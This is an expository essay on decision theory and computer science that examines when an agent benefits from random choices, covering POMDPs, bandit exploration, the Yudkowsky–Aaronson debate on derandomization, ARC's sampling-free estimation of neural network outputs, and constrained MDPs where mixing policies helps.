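# When an agent needs randomness and when it can be removed

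## Where randomness can enter an agent

In decision theory, game theory and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a thermostat, a footballer or a program that plays Go. A deterministic agent always responds to the same inputs in the same way. A stochastic agent also uses a random draw, so it can act differently on identical inputs. Stochastic agents are common. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) mentions the Go program AlphaZero, which randomizes which moves it explores, and pigeons that came to produce sequences of pecks resembling coin flips when varied pecking earned them food.

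Standard decision theory nevertheless finds little for a coin to do. If one option is better, the agent should take it, and if two are equally good, tossing a coin between them adds nothing. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Icard quotes, held that any randomized method has a nonrandomized rival that does better with the same data but takes more thinking. Computer scientists call this kind of replacement derandomization: a deterministic procedure takes over from a random one and does as well, or nearly as well, at some cost in memory, time or knowledge. How large the cost is depends partly on where in the agent the coin sits. ("Coin" here is shorthand for any random draw.)

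### A machine with three parts

Randomness can enter an agent through its initial internal state, its rule for acting or its rule for changing the internal state. The internal state is whatever the agent carries from one step to the next. In a simple thermostat, it could be one bit that reads either "heating" or "idle". The bit switches to "heating" below 19 degrees and to "idle" above 21, and in between it stays as it was. The burner runs whenever the bit reads "heating". A complete description of this thermostat specifies the bit's value at power-on, the rule for running the burner and the rule for switching the bit. Each of the three can be fixed or random.

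| Part | Deterministic thermostat | Stochastic thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Always "idle" | "Heating" or "idle", by a fair coin |
| Action rule | Burner on exactly when the bit reads "heating" | While the bit reads "heating", burner on with probability 0.9 each minute |
| State update | Bit changes only below 19 or above 21 degrees | Between 19 and 21 degrees, bit also flips with probability 0.01 each minute |

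A random starting state can be useful. If a thousand thermostats all start in "heating" after a power cut, their heaters all come on at once. Having each thermostat choose its starting state at random spreads the load.

The action rule is the agent's policy, which gives an action, or probabilities over actions, based on what the agent has observed. An agent with a fixed number of internal states and these three rules is a finite-state controller. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) writes one as three probability distributions: p(n) for starting in state n, p(a | n) for taking action a in state n, and p(n′ | n, o′) for moving to state n′ after observation o′. A deterministic rule is a distribution with all its weight on one value. Each rule can be deterministic (D) or random (R), so there are eight kinds of controller, from DDD to RRR. *Different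 strokes in randomised strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) proves that with finite memory, these kinds differ in what behaviour they can produce.

A small piece of bookkeeping gathers all the randomness in one spot. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, write a random state update as

Z(t+1) = φ(Z(t), Y(t+1), A(t), W(t)),

where Z is the internal state, Y the observation, A the action and W(t) a fresh random number, independent of everything else. The function φ itself is deterministic. The same trick works for the starting state and the action rule, and the string of all the draws together is the agent's seed. Once somebody fixes the seed, the agent is deterministic. A stochastic agent is in this sense a lottery over deterministic ones, though a deterministic agent that has to reproduce a long seed needs somewhere to keep it.

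*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes simplified versions of two learning programs that use randomness in different places. The first, DQN (deep Q-network), learned arcade games from the screen image. It uses randomness in its action rule, making a uniformly random joystick move with a small probability ε and otherwise the move with the highest estimated value. The second keeps K networks, each a plausible estimate of those values, and uses randomness in its state update to select which network to follow. Both programs try unfamiliar moves, but the location of the randomness affects how they explore. DQN draws afresh at every step, while the ensemble follows the same network for a set number of steps before drawing again.

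### What the agent can see

Whether randomness is useful also depends on how much of the world the agent observes. The basic model, the Markov decision process (MDP), has a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent observes the present state in full.

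*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a corridor of four squares, with the goal at the third. The agent can move east or west. Each move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. If the agent could see which square it was in, this would be an MDP, and going east on squares 1 and 2 and west on square 4 would be a good policy that needs no memory.

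In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues actually study there are no numbers. Squares 1, 2 and 4 look identical, and only the goal is recognizable. That makes the corridor a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o) for the probability of observation o on arriving in s′. The agent can still work out where it probably is. Its belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states, given everything it has observed and done so far. Suppose it starts with probability 1/3 on each ordinary square, moves east and does not see the goal. It can now be on square 1 only if it started on 1 or 2 and the move failed, which has probability (1/3 + 1/3) × 0.1 = 0.067. It is on square 2 if it started on 1 and the move worked (0.3), and on square 4 if it started there and the move worked (0.3). Dividing each number by their total, 0.667, gives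 the new belief: 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without the goal in sight, the belief becomes 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. In general,

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

with the sum running over all old states s. This is ordinary arithmetic. The same old belief, action and observation always yield the same new belief.

Kaelbling and colleagues note that a correct belief state contains everything in the agent's past that bears on the present state of the world, so an agent that keeps one can discard the rest of its history. A belief state is a demanding kind of internal state, because the agent has to know the transition function T and the observation function O to compute it. Sinha and Mahajan give a less demanding alternative, a window of the last few observations and actions. A finite-state controller does not track beliefs at all, and according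 to *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), it can be in different internal states at different times even when the belief state is the same.

### One draw or many

Game theorists distinguish two ways for a player to randomise. Suppose a penalty taker faces the same goalkeeper twice in a match and sees which way the keeper dives the first time. A pure strategy is a complete deterministic plan, such as "left first; then right if the keeper went left, and left if the keeper went right". There are eight such plans, with two options for the first kick and two for the second after each possible dive. With a mixed strategy, the player picks one pure strategy at random before the match and then follows it. With a behavioural strategy, the player makes a fresh random draw at each decision point. *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, a set of course slides by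 Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes this as tossing an independent coin every time.

Cristau, David and Horn (2010) give examples of both patterns in ordinary software in *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* A protocol by which a computer chooses its own internet address draws random bits once, at the beginning, so it follows a mixed strategy. The secure shell protocol, ssh, generates a new random session key every hour or every gigabyte. They class it as a "general" strategy, which allows random draws both at the start and along the way.

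One kind can often be translated into the other. Tossing a fair coin before each kick gives the same probabilities as drawing one of the four sequences left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right at random before the match. Conversely, a player who draws between left-left and right-right could instead toss a coin for the first kick and then repeat that kick. By Kuhn's theorem, which the textbook *Game Theory* proves, such translations always exist for a player with perfect recall, who never forgets anything he knew or did. The second translation needs recall because the player has to remember the first kick in order to repeat it. The first translation can require more memory in a long game. Main and Randour note that a player who tosses a coin every round forever needs no memory, whereas an equivalent mixed strategy has to draw from infinitely many plans, infinitely many of which require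 infinite memory.

### Chance, belief and coins

People use the word "probability" here for randomness in the world, for probabilities that an agent represents, and for random draws inside the agent, and the three are easy to confuse. In the corridor, moves fail one time in ten, and the agent stores the probabilities 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If its action rule is fixed, the agent makes no random draws. A completely deterministic machine can store probabilities, update them and act on them.

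All three sources of randomness can appear in the coin-tossing environment of Lu and colleagues. An agent faces several coins, possibly biased, and chooses which one to toss at each step. The world's randomness is in how the coin lands. The designer does not know the biases and describes that uncertainty with a probability distribution over possible environments. If the agent rolls a die to pick its next coin, that is an internal draw. The three can vary separately. For example, if every coin had two heads, the world would no longer be random, but a designer who did not know this would be as uncertain as before.

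Some of the confusion comes from notation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how agents learn from reward, lists the agent's internal states among three interacting stochastic processes. Yet its update formula, z(t+1) = U(z(t), a(t), e(t+1)), has no random input. The internal state varies from run to run because the encoded observations e vary and because the policy may sample its actions. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) divides the agent's state into a record of the current situation, a store of knowledge about the environment, and an "algorithmic" part for things unrelated to the environment, such as clock readings and internally generated random numbers. Under this division, the probabilities an agent represents belong in the store of knowledge, separate from the random numbers it generates.

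Indecision can also be mistaken for randomization. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) imagines Julie, who does not yet know what she will order for lunch tomorrow. She is uncertain about her own action, but she has not adopted a mixed strategy, because she has not chosen to be less certain than she could be. Zollman also requires the coin used to randomize to be independent of the world. For example, a traveller must book either a fast itinerary with a tight connection or a slow, safe one. A coin that landed heads exactly when the first flight was going to be on time would be very useful to her, but only because it carried information about the flight, which a printed forecast could provide equally well.

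### Whose coin, and how random

A computer usually gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short seed into a long string that some class of observers cannot tell from random. A toy version starts with 7 and, at each step, multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. The numbers run 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and then repeat. A penalty taker who shoots left on odd numbers and right on even ones will alternate perfectly, and a keeper will notice within a few kicks. If he shoots left on numbers below 8 and right on the others, the first sixteen kicks are left three times, right three times, left once, right four times, left three times, right once, left once. That pattern is much harder to predict, but a keeper who knows the rule can work out every later kick from the current number.

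The toy generator also has to store its current four-bit number, so an agent that uses it needs a larger internal state than one with a physical source of noise. Icard notes that even pseudorandom bits require considerable resources. He adds that different jobs require different properties. Fooling an opponent requires unpredictability, while assigning patients to a treatment requires only a lack of correlation with their traits, and for some jobs the second hand of a clock is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* similarly observes that a statistical inference may be reliable as long as the sample is representative, whether or not it was selected by genuine chance.

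With more than one agent, it also matters who can see the coin. Suppose two robots must choose the same one of two doors without communicating. If each tosses a private coin, they match half the time. If both read a single shared coin, they always match, and a bystander who cannot see it has only an even chance of guessing the door. The robots could instead agree beforehand on the left door, which works as well as the shared coin unless someone tries to block their way.

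### Three tests

The first test for any use of randomness is whether it raises the best achievable expected reward. The test compares the best deterministic policy with the best policy of any kind, holding the agent's memory, information and computing time fixed. Deterministic policies are a special case of stochastic ones, so allowing randomness can never lower the best expected reward, though it may not raise it.

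The second test is whether the coin saves memory or time, so the deterministic agent is allowed as much more of either as it needs to match the random one. In Icard's example, a driver will pass 35 stop signs. At each sign there is a 0.1 chance of a patrol officer, a ticket costs 20, and stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K in wear on the car. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip 3, for an expected cost of about 27.1. A driver with no memory of earlier signs cannot follow this plan. If he always stops, the cost is 28.1, and if he always skips, the expected cost is 70. But if he skips each sign with probability 0.1, the expected cost is about 27.4, so for this driver the coin passes the first test. It saves very little memory, though, since a counter with four settings is enough to skip the first three signs and stop at the rest. The saving can be far greater in other problems.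 *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) shows that for any number of memory states m, there are problems in which every deterministic machine with m states does hardly better than guessing, while a random machine with two states is almost always right. For time, the comparison is between a program that uses coins and the fastest one that does not.

The third test is whether the coin only hides the agent's choice from someone else. A penalty taker's coin protects him from a goalkeeper who can predict him, and a secret list of directions written the night before would protect him equally well. Against a keeper who can't predict him and dives either way equally often, always shooting left works as well as choosing at random. One way to tell this case from the others is to imagine announcing the result of each toss in advance. This would hurt the penalty taker, because the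 keeper would know which way to dive, but it wouldn't hurt the driver at the stop signs, as long as the officers' positions don't depend on the announcement.

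## A single decision maker with full memory gains nothing from a coin

### The averaging argument

Suppose an agent forgets nothing and faces a world that does not react to its plans. A coin cannot raise the best expected reward open to such an agent, and the proof is short. Write w for the agent's seed, p(w) for the probability of drawing it, and V(w) for the expected reward of the deterministic agent that uses seed w every time. The stochastic agent draws a seed and then behaves exactly like that deterministic agent, so its own expected reward is

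V(random) = Σ p(w) V(w).

The right-hand side is an average over seeds. The seeds can't all do worse than their average, so at least one has V(w) ≥ V(random). An agent that always uses that seed is deterministic and does at least as well as the random one.

*Worse Than Random* (2008), a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a lock with 20 numbers and four steps, which gives 160,000 combinations, all equally likely. An agent that enters a fresh random combination each time needs 160,000 tries on average. If its random seed is fixed, the agent enters one particular sequence. Most sequences repeat combinations that have already failed, but a tiny minority cover all 160,000 without a repeat. Counting upward from 0-0-0-0 is one of these, and it opens the lock after about 80,000 tries on average.

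The proof has three premises. One is that value is linear in probabilities, so that a lottery over plans is worth the average of what the plans are worth. Icard gives a slightly weaker condition that is still enough, which is that value is convex:

V(r δ₁ + (1 − r) δ₂) ≤ r V(δ₁) + (1 − r) V(δ₂)

for any two strategies δ₁ and δ₂ and any r between 0 and 1. A mixture is then never worth more than its best ingredient. Expected reward meets the condition with equality. Some other goals violate it. If a prize is behind one of two doors and the agent cares only about its chance of winning in the worst case, either door alone guarantees nothing, while a coin guarantees one half.

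The argument also needs a fixed environment, in which V(w) is the same whether the agent drew w at random or chose it on purpose. Icard's counterexample is rock-paper-scissors against someone who learns the player's strategy, including its probabilities, before moving. Always playing rock then loses every time, but choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability breaks even on average.

Finally, the agent must be able to choose a good seed and remember it. The driver who forgot earlier stop signs did better with a coin because he lacked that memory. Choosing the seed may also be hard, because the proof shows that a good one exists but not how to find it. Icard points out that solving sequential decision problems exactly is computationally intractable, so he suggests that an agent that has run out of time to think should take the option that looks best, even if it involves a coin.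 The seed is also good only on average over the situations the agent expects, and may be bad in some of them. It is harder to get one seed that works for every input of a given length, but Adleman's theorem in complexity theory shows that one exists for certain algorithms.

### One action per state

The averaging argument could still leave the agent with a very long seed to store. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, it can do with much less: a table that lists one action for each state. To prove this, suppose the agent discounts the future, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ to the power t of its face value, with γ below 1. Consider the equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman,

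V*(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′)],

where the sum runs over next states s′.

The equation has exactly one solution. Putting any guess at the values into the right-hand side gives a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new ones differ by at most γd, because future values are multiplied by γ and taking a maximum cannot widen the gap. Repeating the step shrinks the difference towards zero, so all guesses converge on the same V*.

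No policy can achieve an expected discounted reward above V*, even if it chooses actions at random and uses its entire history. In any state s, each action's expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected V* of the next state is at most V*(s), because V*(s) is the maximum of this quantity over actions. Drawing the action at random gives an average of these values, which is also at most V*(s). Applying this at each of the first n steps from s shows that the expected discounted reward over those steps, plus γⁿ times the expected V* of the state reached, is at most V*(s). As n grows, the last term goes to zero, so the policy's total expected discounted reward is also at most V*(s).

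A policy that takes a maximizing action in every state turns each of these inequalities into an equality, so it earns exactly V*. It is deterministic, stationary (it uses the same rule at every step), and optimal from every starting state. If two actions tie, the agent can choose between them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* conclude that nobody has to search through random policies that depend on history.

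For a worked example, take a café whose coffee machine is either clean or clogged each morning. The owner can serve coffee or spend the day descaling. Serving earns 10 with a clean machine, which then has an even chance of being clogged the next morning, and 4 with a clogged machine, which stays clogged. Descaling earns nothing and guarantees a clean machine the next day. Let γ be 0.9. If the owner serves when the machine is clean and descales when it is clogged, the values satisfy

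V(clean) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 V(clean) + 0.5 V(clogged))

V(clogged) = 0.9 V(clean),

which gives 69.0 and 62.1. With a clogged machine, serving today and returning to the policy tomorrow would be worth 4 + 0.9 × 62.1 = 59.9, which is less than 62.1. With a clean machine, descaling would be worth 0.9 × 69.0 = 62.1, which is less than 69.0. The two values therefore solve Bellman's equation, and the policy is optimal. An owner who tosses a fair coin every morning that the machine is clogged gets 64 from a clean start and 56 from a clogged one. That beats never descaling, which yields 50.9 and 40, but it falls short of the fixed rule.

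The table has to include the date if the café is going to close. With a clogged machine on the last day, the owner should serve, because serving earns 4 and descaling earns 0. With two days left, he should descale, because descaling and then serving from a clean machine is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while serving from a clogged machine on both days is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6. *Lecture 2 Dynamic Programming* (He and Cevher, 2024) states the general rule that a stationary deterministic policy is enough when the horizon is infinite, while a finite horizon calls for a deterministic policy that changes with time.

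### Acting on beliefs

In a POMDP the agent cannot look up the state of the world, but it does know its own belief state, and it can treat that belief as the state of a new decision process. The reward for action a under belief b is the expected reward, Σ b(s) R(s, a). After the action, observation o arrives with probability Pr(o | a, b), and the belief formula converts it into one definite new belief b′. These probabilities depend only on the present belief and action, so the new process is an MDP whose state the agent always observes. Its Bellman equation is

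V*(b) = max over a of [Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | a, b) V*(b′)],

with the first sum over states and the second over observations. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, but the proof above survives, because all it needs is a finite choice of actions and rewards that stay within some limit. An optimal agent can therefore choose its action as a deterministic function of its belief.

The four-square corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates this. After one move east without finding the goal, the agent's belief state gives east and west the same chance of reaching it on the next move, 0.45. After a second failed move east, the agent can infer that it is probably at the east wall. Moving west would now reach the goal with probability 0.68 and moving east with only 0.22, so an agent that wants to get there quickly should turn round. An agent that knew only that it was not at the goal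 could not tell these two situations apart, and a coin might stop it from pushing against the wall for ever.

### Exploring without coins

The belief argument also applies to exploration, because exploring is a decision under uncertainty. An agent does need to explore, since a diner who always orders the dish with the best record may never find a better one. The DQN program of the previous section explores by occasionally moving at random, but a single decision maker with full memory can explore just as well without randomness.

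Suppose a diner will visit a restaurant twice more. The familiar dish is good 55% of the time. He considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely for a new dish, so he gives it a 50% chance of being good on the first try. Ordering the familiar dish twice yields 1.10 good meals on average. If he tries the new dish first, a good meal raises his estimate of its success rate to 2/3, so he orders it again. A bad meal lowers the estimate to 1/3, so he goes back to the familiar dish. This plan yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108 good meals on average. The new dish is worth trying first for the information, and the diner can work this out without a coin. On the last visit, information has no further use, so a diner who still hasn't tried the new dish should order the familiar one.

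Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after slot machines. Course slides from Tulane University describe a bandit as an MDP with a single state, which here is the unchanging restaurant. But the diner's beliefs change after every meal, and a plan has to cover all the beliefs he might come to hold. The number of possible combinations of beliefs grows quickly with the number of dishes.

In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found a way around this when rewards are discounted and the options are independent. He gave each option an index that depends only on its own record. The index is the fixed payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and trying the option with the right to switch to the payment at any time. Always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal. With γ = 0.9, the index of the untried dish is about 0.70,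 although its expected success rate is only 0.5. A diner with this discount factor should therefore try it even if the familiar dish is good 65% of the time.

Upper-confidence rules also explore deterministically and don't require a prior. A common version adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to an option's average reward, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the agent has chosen that option. Suppose that after 100 rounds one slot machine has paid out on 60% of 80 pulls and another on 50% of 20. The scores are 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94 and 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the agent pulls the second machine. Each pull shrinks that machine's bonus, while an unused machine's bonus slowly rises until its score is the highest and the agent pulls it again.

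Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, does choose randomly. The agent draws one possible success rate for each option from its current beliefs and chooses the option with the highest draw, so it chooses each option with the probability that the option is the best. At the restaurant, the diner would try the new dish on the first visit with probability 0.45. Over the two visits he would average about 1.07 good meals, fewer than if he had ignored the new dish, because the method doesn't account for how few visits remain. This flaw matters much less over many visits.

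The coins make the agent simpler, because it needs no index and no plan for future beliefs, only a way to draw from its present ones. They also make choices more varied when several people act on the same information. Suppose ten diners share the same records and must all order before anyone has tasted anything. If they all apply the same deterministic rule, they order the same dish. If each uses Thompson sampling with a private coin, between four and five of them try the new dish on average. A head waiter could get the same spread by assigning five people to each dish. The coins replace that coordination, but they don't beat the best deterministic plan for the whole table.

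### The dispute over noise

In his post, Yudkowsky extended this kind of reasoning into a general suspicion of randomized algorithms. He argued that noise can improve an algorithm only if some step does worse than random, and that anyone who knows enough to notice this can use it to write a better deterministic algorithm. For example, a lockpicker who enters 0-0-0-0 repeatedly would do better to guess at random, and better still to count upward. On a dial lock that tolerates an error of two in either direction, counting upward wastes tries because neighbouring ones cover nearly the same combinations. Random guessing usually beats it, and counting in steps of five beats both.

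His example from machine learning is a small neural network trained on 70 blue cards and 30 red ones that predicts a 90% chance of blue for the next card. The programmer mixes random cards into the training data until the prediction falls to 70%, and credits the noise for the improvement. The error arises because the network changes too much after each card. Making the changes smaller would also correct the prediction, and the network could still learn a pattern such as seven blues followed by three reds, which the random cards would make harder to detect.

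Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions: when opponents try to predict the agent, and when using all of the agent's knowledge takes more computing than it is worth. He also observed that programmers normally use pseudorandom generators, which are deterministic, and don't look for better noise when a search program performs badly.

A day later, in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), Yudkowsky addressed an apparent counterexample. The algorithm predicts yes or no by a weighted vote of n experts and halves the weight of every expert who gets it wrong. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the deterministic version makes at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes. A version that picks its answer at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes on average. With 16 experts and m = 10, the limits are about 34 and 19. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to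 the assumption that a worst-case opponent can foresee the deterministic votes but not the coin tosses. If the opponent gets a copy of the random bits, the lower limit no longer holds. He predicted that the deterministic version would win on ordinary data, and it did when a commenter named Richard simulated independent experts. Another commenter pointed out that testing an algorithm on random data is itself a randomized algorithm.

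The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments. He accepted the averaging argument for any fixed probability distribution over inputs. What concerned him was programs that have to work on inputs for which nobody has a distribution. In his example, a quarter of the bits in a string are 1s, and they are either all in the left half or all in the right half. The task is to find out which half, looking at as few bits as possible. For a string of 1,000 bits, the average numbers of bits examined are roughly these:

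| Rule | String drawn uniformly at random | Worst string for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Search the left half in order; stop at a 1 or after 251 zeros | 126 | 251 |
| Alternate between the halves in a fixed order | 3.5 | 501 |
| Look at random bits | 4 | 4 |

When the string is random, the alternating rule does slightly better than the random rule, as expected from the averaging argument. But every deterministic rule must examine at least 251 bits on some string, while the random rule needs about four on any string.

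A commenter named Don objected that Aaronson was comparing a worst case with an average. But the two averages in the last row are over different things. In the right-hand column, the string is fixed, however bad it is for the agent, and the average is only over the agent's own coin tosses. Yudkowsky did not dispute the result, but he wanted to call the worst-case environment "an adversarial superintelligence who can perfectly read all of your mind" apart from the random bits. Aaronson agreed that his field makes this assumption. He said it does so because programmers rarely know what inputs they will get, and that they need not believe anyone is out to get them. Yudkowsky wrote that you should work relative to your probability distribution once you know it, and Aaronson replied that this was "an enormous 'once.'"

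The two men accept the same theorem but disagree about its premises. Yudkowsky assumes a fixed probability distribution over inputs that does not depend on the algorithm. Aaronson assumes no distribution and judges a rule by how it does on its worst input. That measure is not linear in probabilities, so a random mixture of rules can do better than any single rule in it, as with the two doors. Both said they were in favour of derandomizing, but Aaronson stressed that finding a deterministic replacement is hard work and sometimes impossible.

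Sorting supports Aaronson's side of the case even when no adversary chooses the input. The quicksort algorithm picks one item from a list, the pivot, divides the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats this on each part. If the pivot is always the first item, a list of 1,000 items that is already in order takes 499,500 comparisons. A random pivot brings the average down to about 11,000. Lists that are already in order are common because other programs produce them. Using the middle item as the pivot avoids this problem, but other lists make that rule slow too.

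A commenter named Peter generalized the point by noting that the worst input for a short program has a short description, namely "the worst input for this program", so anyone who thinks simple inputs are more likely must give it some weight. Randomly shuffling the input list first removes this danger. The averaging argument still holds, since for any given distribution over lists some fixed shuffle does at least as well as a random one. But that fixed shuffle must not have a short description, so the program has to store it in full, which a random shuffle avoids.

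Yudkowsky's principle has since become a research programme. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), quotes it in support of a conjecture about neural networks. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation of its structure that would let an estimator match this method in the same time without sampling. The explanation would be no longer than the network's description, up to a constant factor. Suppose a network misbehaves only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to measure the combined probability. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. ARC distinguishes the claim that an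 explanation exists from the stronger claim that one can find it in about the time it takes to train the network. In the same way, showing that a good seed exists is different from finding one.

The deterministic method now exists for multilayer perceptrons with random weights, simple networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that calculates the means, correlations and some higher-order statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. To reach a mean squared error of order ε² in a network of width n, it takes time proportional to n/ε², whereas sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers networks of constant depth with polynomial activation functions and small enough ε. In experiments with four hidden layers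 of width 256, the algorithm beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

Because the weights are random, the problem has a known distribution, and Yudkowsky's side is strongest on such problems. The averaging argument shows that some fixed list of test inputs would do as well as fresh random ones, averaged over networks. Wu and colleagues do much better than such a list by using the weights themselves. Their method handles deep networks less well than sampling does, and trained networks are harder because training creates structure that the estimator has to account for. As of November 2025, ARC had only a partial solution for a network with two layers of weights and just the second layer trained.

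## Constraints and goals that reward mixing

The averaging argument works for an agent that ranks plans by expected reward alone. Many agents have other concerns, such as staying within a budget or getting the best result in the worst case. For them, a mixture of plans can be better than any single plan in it.

### A budget

A weather station on a mountain decides every hour whether to send its readings. Sending earns a reward of 1 and uses one unit of charge, while not sending earns and uses nothing. The solar panel supplies 0.5 units an hour, so average use cannot exceed that rate. If the battery is so large that the station can ignore its level when making each decision, the station has only one state.

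Staying silent is the only one of the two fixed actions that keeps to the budget, and it earns 0. Tossing a fair coin every hour to decide whether to send uses 0.5 units on average and earns 0.5. Sending every other hour also earns 0.5, but the station needs one bit of memory to record whether it sent in the previous hour. A station without that bit needs the coin to earn more than 0 within the budget.

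Computer scientists call this a constrained MDP, which is an MDP with one or more costs, each with a limit on its expected total or long-run average. The averaging argument fails here because it deals with one quantity at a time. Some seed earns at least the average reward and some seed has at most the average cost, but they may be different seeds. Suppose the station tosses its coin only once, on the first day, and then sends either always or never. Always sending earns 1 but exceeds the budget, while never sending stays within the budget but earns 0.

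Discounting makes it harder to replace the coin with a deterministic schedule. With γ = 0.9, the budget is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 discounted units. Alternating from the first hour uses 5.26, which exceeds the budget, and alternating from the second uses 4.74, which leaves some unused. A station can use exactly 5 by sending whenever that hour's discounted unit fits within the remaining budget. Under this rule it sends for six hours, waits for five, sends once more and then sends nothing for over two days. The rule works for any γ of at least 0.5, but the station has to keep track of its remaining budget. With γ = 0, only the first decision counts, so no deterministic schedule can replace the coin.

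*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives an example with γ = 0 in which an agent must maximize its reward while keeping a second score from being negative on average. The agent starts on the left with probability β and otherwise on the right. Starting on the right adds 1 to both the reward and the second score. On the left, staying adds nothing to either, while moving right adds 1 to the reward and subtracts 1 from the second score. If β is 0.75, always moving from the left breaks the constraint, and never moving earns an average reward of 0.25. Moving with probability 1/3 earns 0.5, with an average second score of zero. If β is 0.6, the best probability of moving is 2/3. The best policy therefore depends on the starting distribution, whereas without the constraint a single policy would be best for every starting distribution.

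### How few coins are enough

An agent with K constraints on its costs needs to randomize in at most K states. Let x(s, a) be the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in state s taking action a. The reward and the costs are weighted sums of these fractions, so finding the best policy is a linear program. The fractions must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. For n states, this gives n independent equations, and the limits on costs add K more constraints. A linear program like this has an optimal solution with at most n + K nonzero fractions. If the agent keeps visiting every state, each state has at least one nonzero fraction, so at most K are left for additional actions.

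*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) proves the bound for long-run averages, provided every deterministic policy settles into a single recurring set of states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the matching result for discounted rewards, where the policy uses at most K more actions than a deterministic table. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs is a standard source for such bounds. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses one to limit the randomization in trials that adjust treatment assignment as results come in.

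Ross also shows that the last random choice can be removed when there is one constraint, because a deterministic round-robin policy is then optimal. Alternating at the weather station is a simple case. Ross conjectured that a "steering" policy, which depends on the whole past, is optimal too and needs hardly more storage than a fixed table. The station could steer by sending whenever its average use so far is below 0.5.

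An agent can also randomize just once, by drawing a policy at the start. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a theorem by Feinberg and Rothblum that, for a class of MDPs with K constraints, a single draw among K + 1 deterministic policies is enough. In *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, Sun and Pappas (2026) find that sensors sharing a radio channel need one fewer policy than this count implies. Each of their K sensors has a transmission limit, and another limit applies to total transmissions, so the K + 1 limits would normally require K + 2 policies. Because only one sensor can transmit at a time, total use is the sum of individual use, and K + 1 policies are enough. They also calculate a case in which the optimum requires randomization.

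An agent that picks its plan by a random draw at the start keeps to the budget only on average over draws. That may be acceptable for a thousand stations on one power supply, although an engineer could equally well tell 500 of them to send. The station on the mountain, however, would have an unacceptable even chance of a flat battery. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) requires the constraint to hold at every history the agent can reach, and proves that a deterministic policy is then optimal. After the agent acts on a coin flip, it is at one particular history, where the constraint still applies. Every plan the coin might select must therefore satisfy the constraint by itself, and the best of these plans does at least as well as the mixture.

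Sometimes randomness in the environment can replace randomness in the agent's policy. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) shows that deterministic stationary policies are optimal in a class of problems with "atomless" transitions, in which no single next state has positive probability. If the weather station measured temperature to many decimal places, it could send whenever the last digit was even, a deterministic rule that would look much like coin tossing.

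Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unit of charge used would turn the problem back into an ordinary MDP, but it would not replace the coin. At any penalty below 1 per unit, the station should always send, and at any penalty above 1, it should never send. At exactly 1, all policies tie, including the one that always sends and breaks the budget. The blog post makes the general point that even the right penalty leaves the agent without a way to choose among the tied policies, which the coin provided.

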